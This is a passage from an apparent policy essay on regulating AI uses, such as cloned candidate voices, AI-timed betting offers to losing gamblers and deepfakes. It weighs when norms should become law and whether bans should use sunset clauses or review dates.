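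A moralist could object to the disrespect, but would struggle to call an obvious joke a lie. A Millian and an economist are more likely to disagree about a ban on all cloned voices of candidates in the two days before an election. The economist might accept it if it prevented enough deception, since comedians could publish their jokes a week earlier. The Millian would reply that a government should not decide when people may ridicule it. The Millian has the better argument, because officials would apply the rule when they had most to gain from abusing it.

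### Betting offers timed to a losing streak

A betting company uses AI to predict when a customer who has lost heavily is about to close the app. At that moment the company offers him a free $20 bet, which he can use only if he deposits another $100. He didn't agree to have his losses used against him, even if he agreed to receive promotions when he opened the account. He is also least able to judge an offer while he is trying to win his money back.

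A betting company that uses a customer's recent losses to choose when to send him an offer wrongs him by exploiting his weakness, and a few customers may lose their rent money. Norms will not stop the company, because the offers are profitable and nobody but the customer sees them. Legislators could forbid the practice. Curl and Rozenshtein note that companies often control the data that would reveal psychological harm. The law should therefore also require each betting company to record when customers lose and when it sends them offers, so that a regulator could compare the times.

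Britain makes online gambling companies show customers how long they have been playing and has banned autoplay. A reminder leaves the choice to the customer, but the company can still send a timed offer a minute later. The ban on timed offers would remove the pressure of those offers and still let everyone bet, so it is already a mild rule for bettors.

A moralist who thinks gambling is a vice would want to ban betting itself. A Millian would ban only the seller's methods. An economist's answer depends on how much a dollar matters to the customers who lose money compared with the company's shareholders. Suppose that in one month 9,000 customers each get $5 worth of enjoyment from the offers, while another 1,000 get no pleasure from them and lose $300 each. A ban on the offers would destroy $45,000 of enjoyment and leave $300,000 with the losing customers instead of the company. If every dollar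 counts equally, the ban does more harm than good, because the $300,000 is only a transfer. But the ban is worthwhile if a dollar matters over 15% more to those customers than to the shareholders, which is easy to believe of people who are losing their rent money.

### When a norm should become law

Answers to the six questions can change. A norm should usually become law when most people condemn some grave conduct but a minority continues it because the conduct has become more profitable or easier to hide. If companies began to run thousands of chatbots that courted lonely people for gifts, the girlfriend's disappointment would no longer be a useful guide to the harm. Legislators should then ban the deception for profit but still not regulate private letters.

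Legislatures need not wait for norms to fail when the harm is grave. They could forbid sexual deepfakes without first having teachers discourage them for five years. But a weakening norm is not in itself a reason for a law. People may disapprove less of AI-written emails because they have found that the emails do no damage.

A new law may strengthen the social norm behind it until most people would comply even if the law were repealed. A ban on a grave wrong is still needed for the few who would not.

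### When a ban should lapse

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. A review date on its own requires someone to report on how the law has worked, but the law stays in force unless the legislature repeals it.

The choice between a sunset clause and a review date should depend on whether it would be worse for the ban to end too early or last too long. A sunset clause suits a ban that rests on uncertain evidence and takes away something people value, as California's four-year moratorium on chatbot toys does. A review date suits a ban on an established wrong whose methods keep changing. Sexual deepfakes will still be harmful in five years, but the software that makes them may be very different. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to consider every year whether the Act's list of bans needs changing.

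A fixed expiry date is dangerous for a ban on superintelligence, because a deadlocked legislature could let the ban lapse before anyone had solved the safety problem, and the result might be irreversible. Such a ban should end when researchers meet a defined standard of safety, with regular reviews in the meantime.

The date also has to allow time for evidence. In 1994 the US Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons and large magazines for ten years, but let people keep the millions they already owned. Shortly before the ban expired in 2004, Christopher Koper and other researchers reported that it was too early to judge its full effect on gun crime, but Congress let it lapse. Legislatures can also renew laws with as little regard for evidence. Congress repeatedly extended temporary surveillance powers created after the attacks of September 2001, until several lapsed in 2020.

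Legislators can reduce both problems by deciding beforehand what evidence would justify renewal. For a ban on timed betting offers, a regulator could record customers' losses for a year before the ban and three years after it, and compare them with losses in a similar state without one. The ban would expire unless heavy losses fell by more than they did in the other state.
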